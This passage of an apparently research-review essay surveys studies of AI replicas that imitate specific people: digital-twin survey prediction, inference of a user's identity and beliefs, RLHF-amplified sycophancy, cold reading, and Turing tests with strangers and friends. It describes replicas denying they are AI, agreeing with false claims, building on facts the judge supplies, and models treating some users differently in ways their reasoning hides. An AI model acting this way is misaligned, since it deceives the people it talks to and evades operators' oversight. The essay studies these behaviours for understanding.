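| Twins one point too high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 75% | Yes |

The first set misses only Ana and Eli, each by one point out of a possible four. Its accuracy is (0.75 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75) / 5, or 90%, even though its twins are identical and contain no information about how the five people differ. The second set is less accurate, but its answers correlate perfectly with the real ones. How well a set distinguishes between people shows up in its correlation but can have almost no effect on its accuracy.

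One outcome in Peng and colleagues' data, a rating of how much people felt a lack of control, comes close to this pattern. When the researchers replaced demographic twins with full twins, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The additional answers made the model much better at predicting who felt less in control than others, but brought its predictions hardly any closer to each person's actual rating.

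That outcome was unusually favourable. The average correlation of 0.197 corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. The first version of Park and colleagues' study reported a much higher figure, but it correlated each person's answers across questions, which can give a high result because almost everyone agrees with some statements and rejects others. Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people for each question, which tests whether the twins distinguish one person from another.

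Peng and colleagues also compared the full twins' answers with other sets of answers, on a scale where 0 means identical answers and 1 means opposite extremes. On average, the full twins were 0.252 away from the people they represented, 0.175 away from a model without any personal information, and 0.132 away from the demographic twins. A twin with 500 of a person's answers in its prompt was thus closer to a typical person of the same age, education and politics than to that person.

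The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Like a vague reply, an answer near the middle of the scale is seldom far wrong. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer makes a better impression than the others.

### More answers, better-organised answers, newer models

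Kinzinger and Hartmann got the most favourable result of 2026 with twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. The twins received basic facts about each person and up to 728 of their answers, and had to predict 183 others. Accuracy was on average 5.2 percentage points higher with all of this information than with the basic facts alone, and the correlation was about 0.22 higher. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.590, three times what Peng and colleagues had found.

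The last quarter of the answers added little. The researchers found no difference between adding the questions that divided people most sharply and adding questions at random, so the amount of material mattered more than its selection.

The difference from the American twins' results probably comes more from the questions than from the models. Kinzinger and Hartmann drew their test questions at random from the same questionnaires that supplied the twins' records. About two-thirds of the questions concerned migration, housing, work or income, and fewer than 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. A person's answers about rent, household size and employment are a good guide to their other answers on the same subjects. Peng and colleagues tested their twins in new studies, with material the participants had not seen before. A replica may therefore be good at filling gaps in a person's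 record but poor at predicting what that person would think of something new.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the answers that members of a long-running Dutch panel gave from 2023 onwards, using the same people's earlier answers. On the panel's recurring questionnaires, a model with no information about the respondent chose exactly the right answer 47.8% of the time. The best digital twin, which combined background facts, a summary of earlier answers and a search for relevant ones, reached 53.6%. The same model with background facts alone reached 51.5%, so years of earlier answers added about two percentage points.

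The earlier answers came from different questionnaires, so the design cannot separate the effect of time passing from the effect of changing the subject. Jia and colleagues also found that the twins did worst on questions that divide people and on respondents with unusual patterns of answers. This is a serious weakness in a replica, because unusual answers distinguish the target from everyone else.

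Ordinary writing may be an even weaker source than old survey answers. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had the models answer a personality questionnaire as those people. The answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and longer excerpts did not steadily reduce the error. For people with very high or very low scores, the models often gave answers that scored near the middle.

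Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models a person's actual personality scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 could turn the scores into fairly consistent answers, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. So much of the difficulty seems to be inferring the personality from the posts. The study used GPT-4 and other older models, so newer ones may infer more from the same text.

Two smaller studies with the Twin-2K-500 data tested whether the twins make poor use of the information they are given. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had a model rewrite each person's answers as a profile in three parts: background, way of making decisions, and preferences. Across 100 people, twins given the profile were more accurate than twins given the raw answers, by 1.27 percentage points with one model and 1.19 with another. Most of the gain came from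 the preferences section and from questions about buying products, which made up a third of the scored items. When the researchers gave all 17 tasks equal weight, the gain remained significant for only one model.

*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) reduced the records much further. To predict whether someone would buy a product at a given price, the system kept only seven survey answers, about restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, and added a rule for when each should count. The researchers tested it on 30 people and 20 products not used to develop the rule, and compared the predictions with the answers those people had given on two occasions. Accuracy rose from 57% to 62% on the first and from 56% to 63% on the second.

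Larger models that read the full set of answers did not reliably improve on the original 57% and 56%. The records evidently contained the relevant information, but the extra material seems to have made it harder for the models to use. Even so, the participants repeated their own yes-or-no answers 85% of the time, and the seven answers would help little with questions about religion or friendship.

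Newer models seem to have improved more at estimating differences between groups than at predicting individuals' answers. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, had several models stand in for 1,056 Democrats and Republicans who had rated their own party and the other one. Between GPT-4.1-mini and the newer GPT-5.4, the average error in the estimated differences between the parties fell by almost half, from 44.8 to 23.3 points. The correlation with individual answers, after allowing for party, rose only from 0.190 to 0.222. Between two versions of the Qwen models, the average error fell, but the correlation also fell slightly, from 0.195 to 0.187. Peng and colleagues tried models up to Gemini 3 Pro and found no setting with an average correlation above 0.232.

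Park and colleagues' results are more encouraging, and also suggest that the material about a person matters more than the model. With interviews and survey answers in the prompt, a fairly small open model matched 69.0% of survey answers, less than four percentage points behind Claude Opus 5.5. When the researchers fine-tuned the small model on how other participants had answered the test questions, it reached 75.2%, the best result in the study. When they fine-tuned it with demographics instead of the interviews and survey answers, it reached only 62.2%. Learning how people in general answer a question helped most when the model also had detailed information about the individual.

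### When the model knows too much

Fuller records can narrow the gaps in what a replica knows about a person, but they do little to stop it from knowing things the person doesn't. Peng and colleagues gave their digital twins people's answers, including wrong ones, to 85 questions testing reasoning and knowledge. Yet when the new studies asked questions with objectively correct answers, for example about fees and surcharges, the twins tended to answer perfectly, while the people they modeled did not. Peng and colleagues compare this to the "curse of knowledge", people's difficulty in imagining not knowing what they know.

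The twins' reasoning showed the same excess. Wang, Hunt and colleagues re-examined 12 classic experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data, in which two groups of people saw different versions of a question. In one experiment, seeing an irrelevant high or low number before making an estimate shifted people's average estimate by 0.93 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary, but shifted the twins' by only 0.12. In another, people judged a decision more favourably, by 0.49 standard deviations, when they learned that it had turned out well, while the twins showed almost no difference.

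But the twins were sometimes less rational than people. In the Linda problem, people tend to rate it as more probable that a woman is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. The twins made this error more strongly than the participants did. Peng and colleagues saw something similar with the tendency to accept a preselected option. Their twins showed it in a classic version of the experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training text describes the famous experiments and their results, so the twins give the answers reported in the literature. A replica can therefore know too much about how people are supposed to behave, as well as too much about the world.

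In the economic games of Park and colleagues, people often gave up money that a purely self-interested player would have kept, while the simulations stayed closer to the profitable choice. Adding interviews and survey answers did not correct this. The average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the full material, compared with 0.21 when participants played again two weeks later. Fine-tuning did not reduce this tendency either. An operator could instruct the model to make more mistakes, but a convincing replica would have to make the same mistakes as the target, which requires information about what those are.

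## How does a system work out what the person it faces expects?

A replica's gaps matter less if it can say what the judge expects to hear, but different judges expect different things. A mother may remember her son as shy while his colleagues know him as the loudest person in the office, so a reply that satisfies her might surprise them.

### Three steps

A system fits its reply to a particular judge in three steps. First, it infers who the judge is, for example an older relative rather than a colleague. Next, it infers what that judge believes about the target, such as that he hated his last job. Then it writes a reply that agrees with that belief, in wording the judge will find natural.

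A language model need not carry out these steps one after another, but researchers can test them separately. They have measured how well models infer a writer's attributes from text and how far models adapt their style and opinions to a user. They have done little to measure the step in between, inferring what a judge believes about the target. Shi, Wellyanto, Guo and their colleagues did not test it in their replica experiments, and the closest measurements concern what people want from an answer or what they think about public questions.

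The middle step matters because it determines how specific a reply can safely be. An ideal impostor would choose the reply r with the highest value of

**P(judge accepts r) = Σ P(b | conversation) × P(judge accepts r | b)**

where b runs over the beliefs the judge might hold about the target. In this invented example, the judge asks about an old job and remembers that the target either loved it or hated it.

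| Reply | Accepted if the judge remembers "loved it" | Accepted if the judge remembers "hated it" | Overall, if both are equally likely | Overall, if "loved it" is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I loved that job" | 90% | 10% | 50% | 82% |
| "It had its moments" | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The vague reply is better unless the system can tell what the judge remembers, in which case the definite reply is better. A language model does not calculate this explicitly, but training that rewards replies people accept would push it toward the same choices.

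### Inferring who the judge is

Learning to predict text also teaches a model to infer things about whoever wrote the text, because a teenager and a retired lawyer will continue the same sentence differently. *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, an essay that proposes training models as interviewers, suggests that models therefore probably represent an author's personality, identity and morality internally.

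*Beyond Memorization* (Staab and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad test of how well language models infer personal details from what someone writes. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the test used 520 Reddit profiles labelled by hand with age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4 read each person's comments, and its first guess was right 84.6% of the time. With three guesses, the best accuracy was 95%. The models needed about a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that people needed for the same work.

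An average over eight attributes hides large differences in difficulty, since a guess about sex is far more likely to be right by chance than a guess about birthplace. The labels were also supplied by people, so the score partly measures whether GPT-4 drew the same conclusions as a careful human reader.

A judge in a chat usually writes much less than a Reddit user has posted. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) includes a test closer to that amount of text. From a single question alone, a GPT model predicted an attribute of the person who had asked it, and was right about 55% of the time across 200 questions. Some of these predictions may have been right because the attribute value is common.

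Other recent tests treat guessing differently. *InferPriv* (2026) gives a model one outgoing message and allows it up to three guesses at a private attribute of the writer, without a list of possible answers. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) gives a model an assistant's accumulated notes on a user after every five sessions. The model fills in 24 items from fixed lists but may answer "undetermined". This second design resembles the situation of a replica that keeps talking to the same judge, because each conversation provides more to infer from.

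Sometimes the system has the judge's name or e-mail address, so it has little to infer. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave models the identities of 280 people and compared the models' answers on tasks unrelated to who was asking. When the user appeared to be a well-known figure in AI, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would do. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the drop was 5.0 points. In the main experiment, the models' reasoning mentioned a recognisable user in only 0.84% of trials. An operator who reads a replica's reasoning may therefore not notice that it treats some judges differently.

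### A summary of the user in 128 numbers

Researchers can also look inside a language model for its *user model*, which is what it has inferred about the person it is talking to. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*.

Holmov and colleagues first took about 58,000 conversations and prompts, nearly half of them from ordinary chatbot users, and asked each model multiple-choice questions about 13 user attributes, such as gender, continent, income and emotional state. Because models tend to favour certain answer letters, the researchers rotated the options and averaged the results. They call the resulting probabilities, for instance 70% for middle income, 20% for high and 10% for low, the model's beliefs.

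They then used two copies of the same model. The first copy reads the conversation. At one layer, its internal state after the last token is a list of 4,096 numbers, and a matrix A compresses this list to 128. The second copy sees only a question about the user, never the conversation. A matrix B converts the 128 numbers back to full length and adds them to the second copy's internal state:

**v = A × (state of the first copy)**

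**new state of the second copy = old state + B × v**

Training adjusts A and B until the second copy gives nearly the same probabilities as the model does when given the conversation. The language model's weights stay fixed. The 128 numbers are the second copy's only source of information about the user. The method is called Belief Self-Distillation because it trains on the model's own answers.

Simple classifiers could read the model's beliefs from the 128 numbers almost as well as from the full list, scoring within four points. The researchers could also change those beliefs. To make the model treat a user as female instead of male, they subtracted the average summary for "male" from the average for "female" and added the result to the model's state. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits flipped 78% of the model's answers about the edited attribute. The usual method, which calculates the same difference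 from the full internal state, flipped 21%, and a random change of the same size flipped 13%.

The advantage over the usual method was smaller in the other two models, at 23 percentage points in OLMo-3-7B and 13 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-8B, random changes alone flipped 27% of the answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edits also changed 37% of answers about the other 12 attributes, so attributes in a user model, such as gender and income, cannot be altered one at a time.

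The summary influences open-ended responses as well as multiple-choice answers. In examples from Holmov and colleagues, editing the summary to lower the inferred income leads to cheaper travel suggestions, and another edit changes the protagonist of a story.

Belief Self-Distillation recovers what the model believes about the user, but Holmov and colleagues did not compare these beliefs with the real people's attributes, and warn that they may be inaccurate or stereotyped. The average summary in each model corresponded to a male, European, middle-income, apolitical and emotionally neutral user, and the summaries of individual conversations were close to it. A replica built on such a model might treat a judge who reveals little as roughly this default user.

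A further experiment showed that stating an attribute and revealing it indirectly have different effects inside a model. Classifiers trained on users who announced their attributes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar announcements in Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.43 on natural conversations. Classifiers trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. Results from experiments that give the model a written profile may therefore not hold for a replica that must infer the same facts from chat.

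### What the judge believes about the target

None of the 13 attributes concerns what the user thinks of somebody else. A direct test of whether a model can infer this would be easy to design. Researchers could ask the target's friends in advance what they believe about the target, give a model part of a conversation with each friend, and have it predict that friend's answers. The questions would have to cover some mistaken beliefs, such as that the target still smokes, because otherwise a model could score well using only facts about the target. Tests of reasoning about false beliefs do something similar with invented characters.

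The closest available result concerns what users want from an answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, collected 12,000 real conversations with a chatbot. From each user's follow-up messages, they extracted what the user had hoped to get from the first answer, such as a shorter text or more practical advice. Six models then read only the opening request and predicted these expectations. The measure was

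**coverage = expectations the model predicted / expectations the user revealed**

averaged over conversations. Users revealed 2.91 expectations on average, but even with ten predictions per request, the best model covered only about 40% of them. Models foresaw wishes about organisation and presentation more often than practical requirements.

This figure may understate what models can predict. People complain about what the first answer lacked, so expectations it already met seldom appear in follow-up messages. Five of the six models were also small, and the sixth, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

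Models are only moderately good at predicting people's opinions on general questions. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) used statements by 5,775 members of a debate website to test how well nine fairly small models could predict whether a member would agree with a new statement. The score weighs agreement and disagreement equally, so guessing gives about 50 out of 100.

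| Information about the member | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5 |
| Demographics | 56.0 |
| Earlier opinions | 56.5 |
| Both | 57.8 |

The best model scored 63.5 when given both demographics and earlier opinions. Demographics were especially useful for politics and religion, while earlier opinions helped more with subjects such as cars and travel. A person's opinion of a particular friend depends largely on their history together, which is hard to infer from demographics or opinions on public questions.

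Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, propose a different probe, in which the model answers the user and then writes the user's next message too. Researchers could do the same with a replica and compare the predicted message with what the judge wrote. A system that had worked out what the judge expects of the target should predict which replies would surprise the judge.

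### Matching the judge's way of writing

People adjust how they speak and write to the person they are addressing, which linguists call accommodation. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested whether language models do this too. They took dialogues by English learners, film scripts and radio interviews, and had a model replace one of the two speakers after at least five turns. They compared the model's replies with the original human replies and with lines picked at random.

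For features such as message length, they used the formula

**similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)**

where a is the value for the reply and b is the value for the message before it. A 12-word reply to a 10-word message scores 0.91, and a 30-word reply scores 0.50.

The researchers ran 16 models on all three collections, which gave 48 comparisons. In 81% of these, the models matched the length of the previous message significantly better than random lines did, and in 62.5% they matched it better than the human replies did. In 79%, they also reused more of the other speaker's words than people did. Models trained to follow instructions, which include most chatbots, generally adapted less than other models, but they repeated names from the previous message more often than people did.

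None of the conversations was spontaneous, and the models had no particular person to imitate. For a replica, matching the judge's style can conflict with matching the target's. If the target answers everyone in four words, a replica that answers a long message at length is out of character. Fine-tuning on the target's real replies may reduce the conflict, because they show how the target adapts to different friends.

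### Telling people what they want to hear

Models can also adapt the content of their replies to the user. One form of this is sycophancy, the tendency to side with users even when they are wrong. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because of sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training on human approval can strengthen this tendency.

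In this kind of training, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give replies scores that reproduce these choices:

**P(people prefer reply 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))**

Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring replies, while keeping it reasonably close to the original model. In the ideal case, the result is

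**new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)**

where β is the strength of the training.

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing reply in 73% of comparisons, that reply scores 1 point higher than the correction. Training on this moderate preference raises the model's rate of agreement to 54% with β = 1, 76% with β = 2 and 90% with β = 3.

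Training has much less effect if the original model was already confident in its answer. If it agreed only 1% of the time before training, β = 2 would raise that to 7%. A model has little firm knowledge about a private person, so the formula suggests that a replica would be especially likely to agree with claims about the target's life, though Shapira and colleagues did not test replicas.

The same formula makes a model more truthful when people prefer corrections. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they compared the scores of 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. On those questions, generating more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made the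 kept reply more likely to agree with the user, while on the rest it made agreement less likely.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that people's choices favour agreement only weakly. In three collections of human comparisons, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. In many cases, the user was right and agreement was appropriate. These figures are averages, and the gap varied widely for mistaken moral claims, from 23.4 points in one collection to −2.3 in another. Even a weak preference can matter, because strong training magnifies it.

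Developers also use language models as raters, and these can reward agreement too. In an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, an automatically written marking guide for "supportiveness" gave credit for validating the user's views. When they trained a small Llama model with 20 such guides, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, it agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% after training with 20 opposite guides.

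Information about the user had a larger effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The rise ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the effect depended on how well the profile fitted the message. The effect fell to 3.87 points when about 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation followed the profile.

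This links information about the user to the answers a model gives to please them. However, the users were synthetic and the models received ready-made profiles. Holmov and colleagues' comparison of stated and inferred attributes is a reason not to assume that inferred attributes would have the same effect.

Without a profile, models also agreed inappropriately more often when the user seemed closed to disagreement (34.2% of cases) than when the user seemed open to it (14.0%). A judge who states a false memory with complete confidence may therefore be more likely to hear a replica confirm it. Such agreement would help the replica with some judges, but a friend who knows that the target argues about everything would find it strange.

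### What the judge contributes

Fortune-tellers can use *cold reading* to seem to know a great deal about a client they have never met. They start with statements that suit many people, watch how the client reacts and build on whatever the client confirms or adds. The technique relies heavily on the client finding personal meaning in general remarks.

Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, measured how readily people accept vague statements as descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the *Barnum effect*. He gave 39 psychology students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them what appeared to be an individual report. All the reports contained the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book, such as that the reader wanted to be liked and was sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated how well the report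 described them at 4.26 on average. Forer was their teacher, which probably made them more trusting, and he did not test whether they would have preferred a genuine individual report.

A cold reader doesn't need to intend any deception. The psychologist Ray Hyman recalled in *Cold Reading* (1977) that he read palms as a young man and came to believe in palmistry because his clients kept confirming what he told them. At a friend's suggestion, he began telling clients the opposite of what their palms supposedly showed, and they were just as impressed.

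A judge talking to a replica can supply a fact and then mistake it for proof of identity when the replica repeats it. In an invented example, Nadia believes she is writing to her old flatmate Paul. The replica's records contain nothing about any trip they took together. When it writes that it has been thinking about the old days, Nadia asks whether he means the sailing weekend, and the replica answers that it still laughs about that. She replies that she has never seen anyone so seasick, and asks what became of Anders, the skipper. A few days later, the replica mentions that it walked past a harbour and thought of Anders. Nadia is now certain that this is Paul, because hardly anyone else knows the name.

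Nadia supplied the sailing, the seasickness and the name. The replica only made a remark that would suit any old friend and then agreed with her. The system can do this without a plan because her messages are part of the text that the model continues. A memory system such as the one by Xu and colleagues could also keep the name for a later chat. The name should not change the odds in the judge's formula, since an impostor who has read her message can repeat it as easily as Paul can, but Nadia remembers the name and has forgotten who mentioned it first.

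The exchange also gave Nadia a chance to notice the replica. If she had confused Paul with another friend who was on the boat, the real Paul would probably have corrected her.

### Are chatbots cold readers?

In *The LLMentalist Effect*, Bjarnason (2023) argued that people read meaning into plausible, general statements, which makes chatbots seem intelligent much as it makes psychics seem to have special powers. If the same is true of replicas, judges would recognise the target mainly because they read a likeness into the replies. Vague replies, repeated names and training on approval all fit this account.

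Unlike a cold reader, who has no information about the client beforehand, many replicas have a great deal about the target. Digital twins with interview transcripts matched people's survey answers better than twins with demographics alone, with no client there to help them. When stage performers secretly research a client in advance, they call it *hot reading*. A replica with ten years of messages is closer to a hot reader, and the comparison with cold reading applies mainly to what its records don't cover.

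The success of the *Question Time* imitations in the study by Herbold and colleagues is also hard to explain as cold reading, because the model had no reactions from the raters to build on. The Barnum effect could explain part of that success.

Language models also make mistakes that a careful cold reader would avoid. The replica that said it had bought a 4K camera made a specific, checkable claim without first finding out whether the friend would believe it. Models also contradict users more often than a fortune-teller safely could. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models avoided inappropriate agreement in most cases, even with users who seemed closed to disagreement.

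Hyman's experience shows that a reading can work even when the reader sincerely believes in it, so the common objection that a language model has no intention to deceive is not decisive. A more serious objection is that Forer's students judged statements about themselves, whereas a replica's judge mostly assesses statements about someone else and may be less eager to find them true.

Researchers could measure the judge's contribution by having friends of the target talk to replicas. They would record who mentioned each fact first and ask the friends at intervals how sure they were that they were talking to the target. If the comparison with cold reading is right, the friends' confidence should rise about as much when the replica repeats something they told it as when it mentions something from its own records.

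## How often do written replicas fool strangers, and how often friends?

A friend of the target can compare a reply with years of messages and shared events, while a stranger has only a general idea of how people talk and perhaps a few facts about the target. Most experiments with strangers don't test impersonation of a specific person, and the judge only has to decide whether a conversation partner is human.

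### Strangers looking for a human

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports on a public online game in which each judge talked to one partner. With its most successful prompt, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled experiment that repeated the comparison with five-minute chats. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of chats, real people in 67%, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 22%. Real people therefore did 13 points better than GPT-4. Because judges talked to a single partner, that gap is a better measure than how close 54% is to a coin toss, which is the basis for the second paper's title.

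Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a much larger game by Jannai and colleagues, in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players who faced a model recognised it in only 60% of games.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, who took turns as judge and as human partner. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes and then chose which was human. The table shows how often judges chose the machine.

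| Machine | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without a persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 did only half as well, even though the shorter prompt still included recent news and an instruction to convince the judge that it was human. The model could write in a way that judges found human, but it did so less often without detailed instructions, so any test of a replica also tests the prompt its operator wrote.

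Jones and Bergen explain that GPT-4.5 could seem more human than a human because judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and real people don't always fit it. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they thought a modern AI would not be so rude. Unlike GPT-4.5, the human partners had no instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old. Jones and Bergen suspect that these people might have done as well as the model with such instructions.

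Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 online workers and a fixed length of 15 minutes. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5, so they gave the persona to GPT-5. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of 150 games and Llama in 56% of 151. They still could not pick out the human, although a typical conversation now had 22 messages instead of 8. Both the model and the length had changed, so GPT-5's lower figure does not show that longer chats help judges. Llama was in both versions, and its rate among online workers fell only from 65% to 56%.

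The judges' questions help explain why they did so poorly. In the five-minute games, 61% of judges' conversations included small talk, and half included questions about opinions, feelings or experiences. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about being in love or walking in the wind, and questions about human experience were among the least effective. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or used well-known tricks to make a model abandon its instructions. They were also more often right when they picked a partner as the human for not knowing something they expected an AI to know.

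Students identified the human more often than online workers did, whichever machine in the table they faced. They could ask each other about campus lunch spots or the latest slang, which made them slightly less like strangers. Jones and Bergen suggest this shared background may explain the difference, but the students also did better with nearly every other kind of question. They still judged GPT-4.5 with a persona, rather than their fellow student, to be the human in more than two-thirds of games.

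*Identity from the Outside* points out that successfully playing a fictional person in such tests does not show that a model resembles any real person.

### Readers who know a philosopher's work

Readers of a public thinker know the thinker's views but don't know the thinker personally. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without selecting the best ones. Then 425 participants tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

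According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 25 experts on Dennett's work identified his real answer 51% of the time, though Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected them to do substantially better. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while people with no background in philosophy did little better than guessing.

It would be easy to conclude from the 51% that the model fooled experts half the time. But the model had four chances per question, so each machine answer attracted only about 12% of the experts' choices, compared with 51% for Dennett's. If the experts had kept the same preferences while choosing between Dennett and a single machine answer, they would have picked Dennett about four times in five:

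**0.51 / (0.51 + 0.1225) ≈ 0.81**

The experts could therefore tell the two apart fairly well, though far from perfectly. They read short finished answers and could not ask the author to defend them. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a current model would probably be harder to recognise. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, newer models that had been fine-tuned imitated novelists' styles better than trained writers did.

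### The same replies before strangers and acquaintances

Guo and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of whether knowing the target matters, because they showed the same written replies to people who knew the volunteer being imitated and to people who didn't. Seven people who had been his friends for at least three years ranked six replies to a question by how plausibly they came from him. One reply was his own, and the other five came from the replicas described earlier. Five strangers did the same after reading a profile of his work experience, education and demographics.

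The acquaintances ranked the volunteer's own replies first most often. In direct comparisons, they also preferred them to the replies of the best replica, which combined memory and fine-tuning. The strangers significantly preferred the replies of the replica with a memory but no fine-tuning to the real ones.

That same replica was in the weakest group among the acquaintances. A stranger may find its longer, more hedged answers thoughtful and believable, but a friend may know that the volunteer usually gives his opinion in one line. An operator who tested replicas only on strangers could therefore choose one that is among the least convincing to friends.

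Acquaintances probably preferred the real replies to the best replica's by a modest margin. Guo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.006 for this preference, meaning that judges with no preference would produce a result at least this lopsided 0.6% of the time. In another comparison, acquaintances preferred one replica to another 61% of the time, with a p-value of 0.0006. If the two comparisons involved similar numbers of judgements, the higher p-value suggests that acquaintances chose the volunteer over the best replica less than 61% of the time.

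One group had seven judges and the other had five, so a few unusual people could have changed the result. The judges also ranked isolated replies, so the experiment could not show whether a replica would contradict itself or run out of things to say in a conversation.

### Three minutes with someone you know

Shi and colleagues built replicas of 12 people and tested them in live chats with 114 judges who knew those people, from distant acquaintances to close family. Each chat began with one of 120 prepared topics. Some, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, mainly tested style, while others asked for personal information, such as a favourite holiday. After three minutes, the judge rated the partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human).

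The best fine-tuned replica passed in 44.4% of chats, 26 points below the rate for the real people. The margin of error is about 11 points either way if the chats were independent, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. Among the prompted replicas, the one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed in 25% of chats, compared with 12.5% for OpenAI's o1 and 5.4% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a memory of the target's life like the others, but its polished, professional tone revealed that it was a replica.

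Layered memory raised the pass rate by 2.3 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so the experiment could have missed a considerable effect in either direction.

Judges also mistook real people they knew for AI in about three chats out of ten. They knew that many partners would be AI systems, and this suspicion contributed to their errors. Judges' accuracy did not improve over the rounds, even though the researchers told them after each chat who the partner had been. In Jones and Bergen's public game, players who had completed more games were more accurate, which suggested that practice helps. Judges in the later study may have had too few chats to improve.

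Judges' experience with AI and how often they exchanged messages with the target both predicted their accuracy. Judges who seldom texted the target struggled to recognise them, even when the two were siblings or good friends. This makes sense if judges mainly recognise a style of writing, since a brother who always phones may know the target well without knowing how she punctuates her messages.

#### Questions about the here and now

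Shi and colleagues found that questions about current events and surroundings exposed the replicas most reliably. When a conversation turned to a Super Bowl party, for example, judges who asked about the recent halftime show could identify the AI. Asking where the partner was, or what conditions were like there, also worked. The researchers noticed this pattern in chats where judges chose their own questions, so the judges who asked these questions may also have been better at recognising the target in other ways.

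In Jones and Bergen's tests, by contrast, asking about the weather was among the least effective strategies. Their judges did not know where the partner was, so any ordinary answer was plausible. A friend often knows where the target is and what the weather is like there, such as that it is snowing in Chicago. Jones and Bergen had also given their models recent news, which partly fixes the weakness that Shi and colleagues found.

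A replica with web search could now look up a halftime show or the weather in a given city. It would still need the target's current location, and a friend may have heard about a trip that appears in no record. This strategy is therefore likely to work more because the questions concern the target's present life than because they are topical.

Tricks aimed at AI systems in general were among the most successful strategies in Jones and Bergen's tests, but they worked less well for Shi and colleagues' judges, partly because the judges relied on outdated ones. Asking the partner directly whether it was an AI did not work, because the replicas stayed in character and denied it.

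### Ten minutes with the target and an impostor

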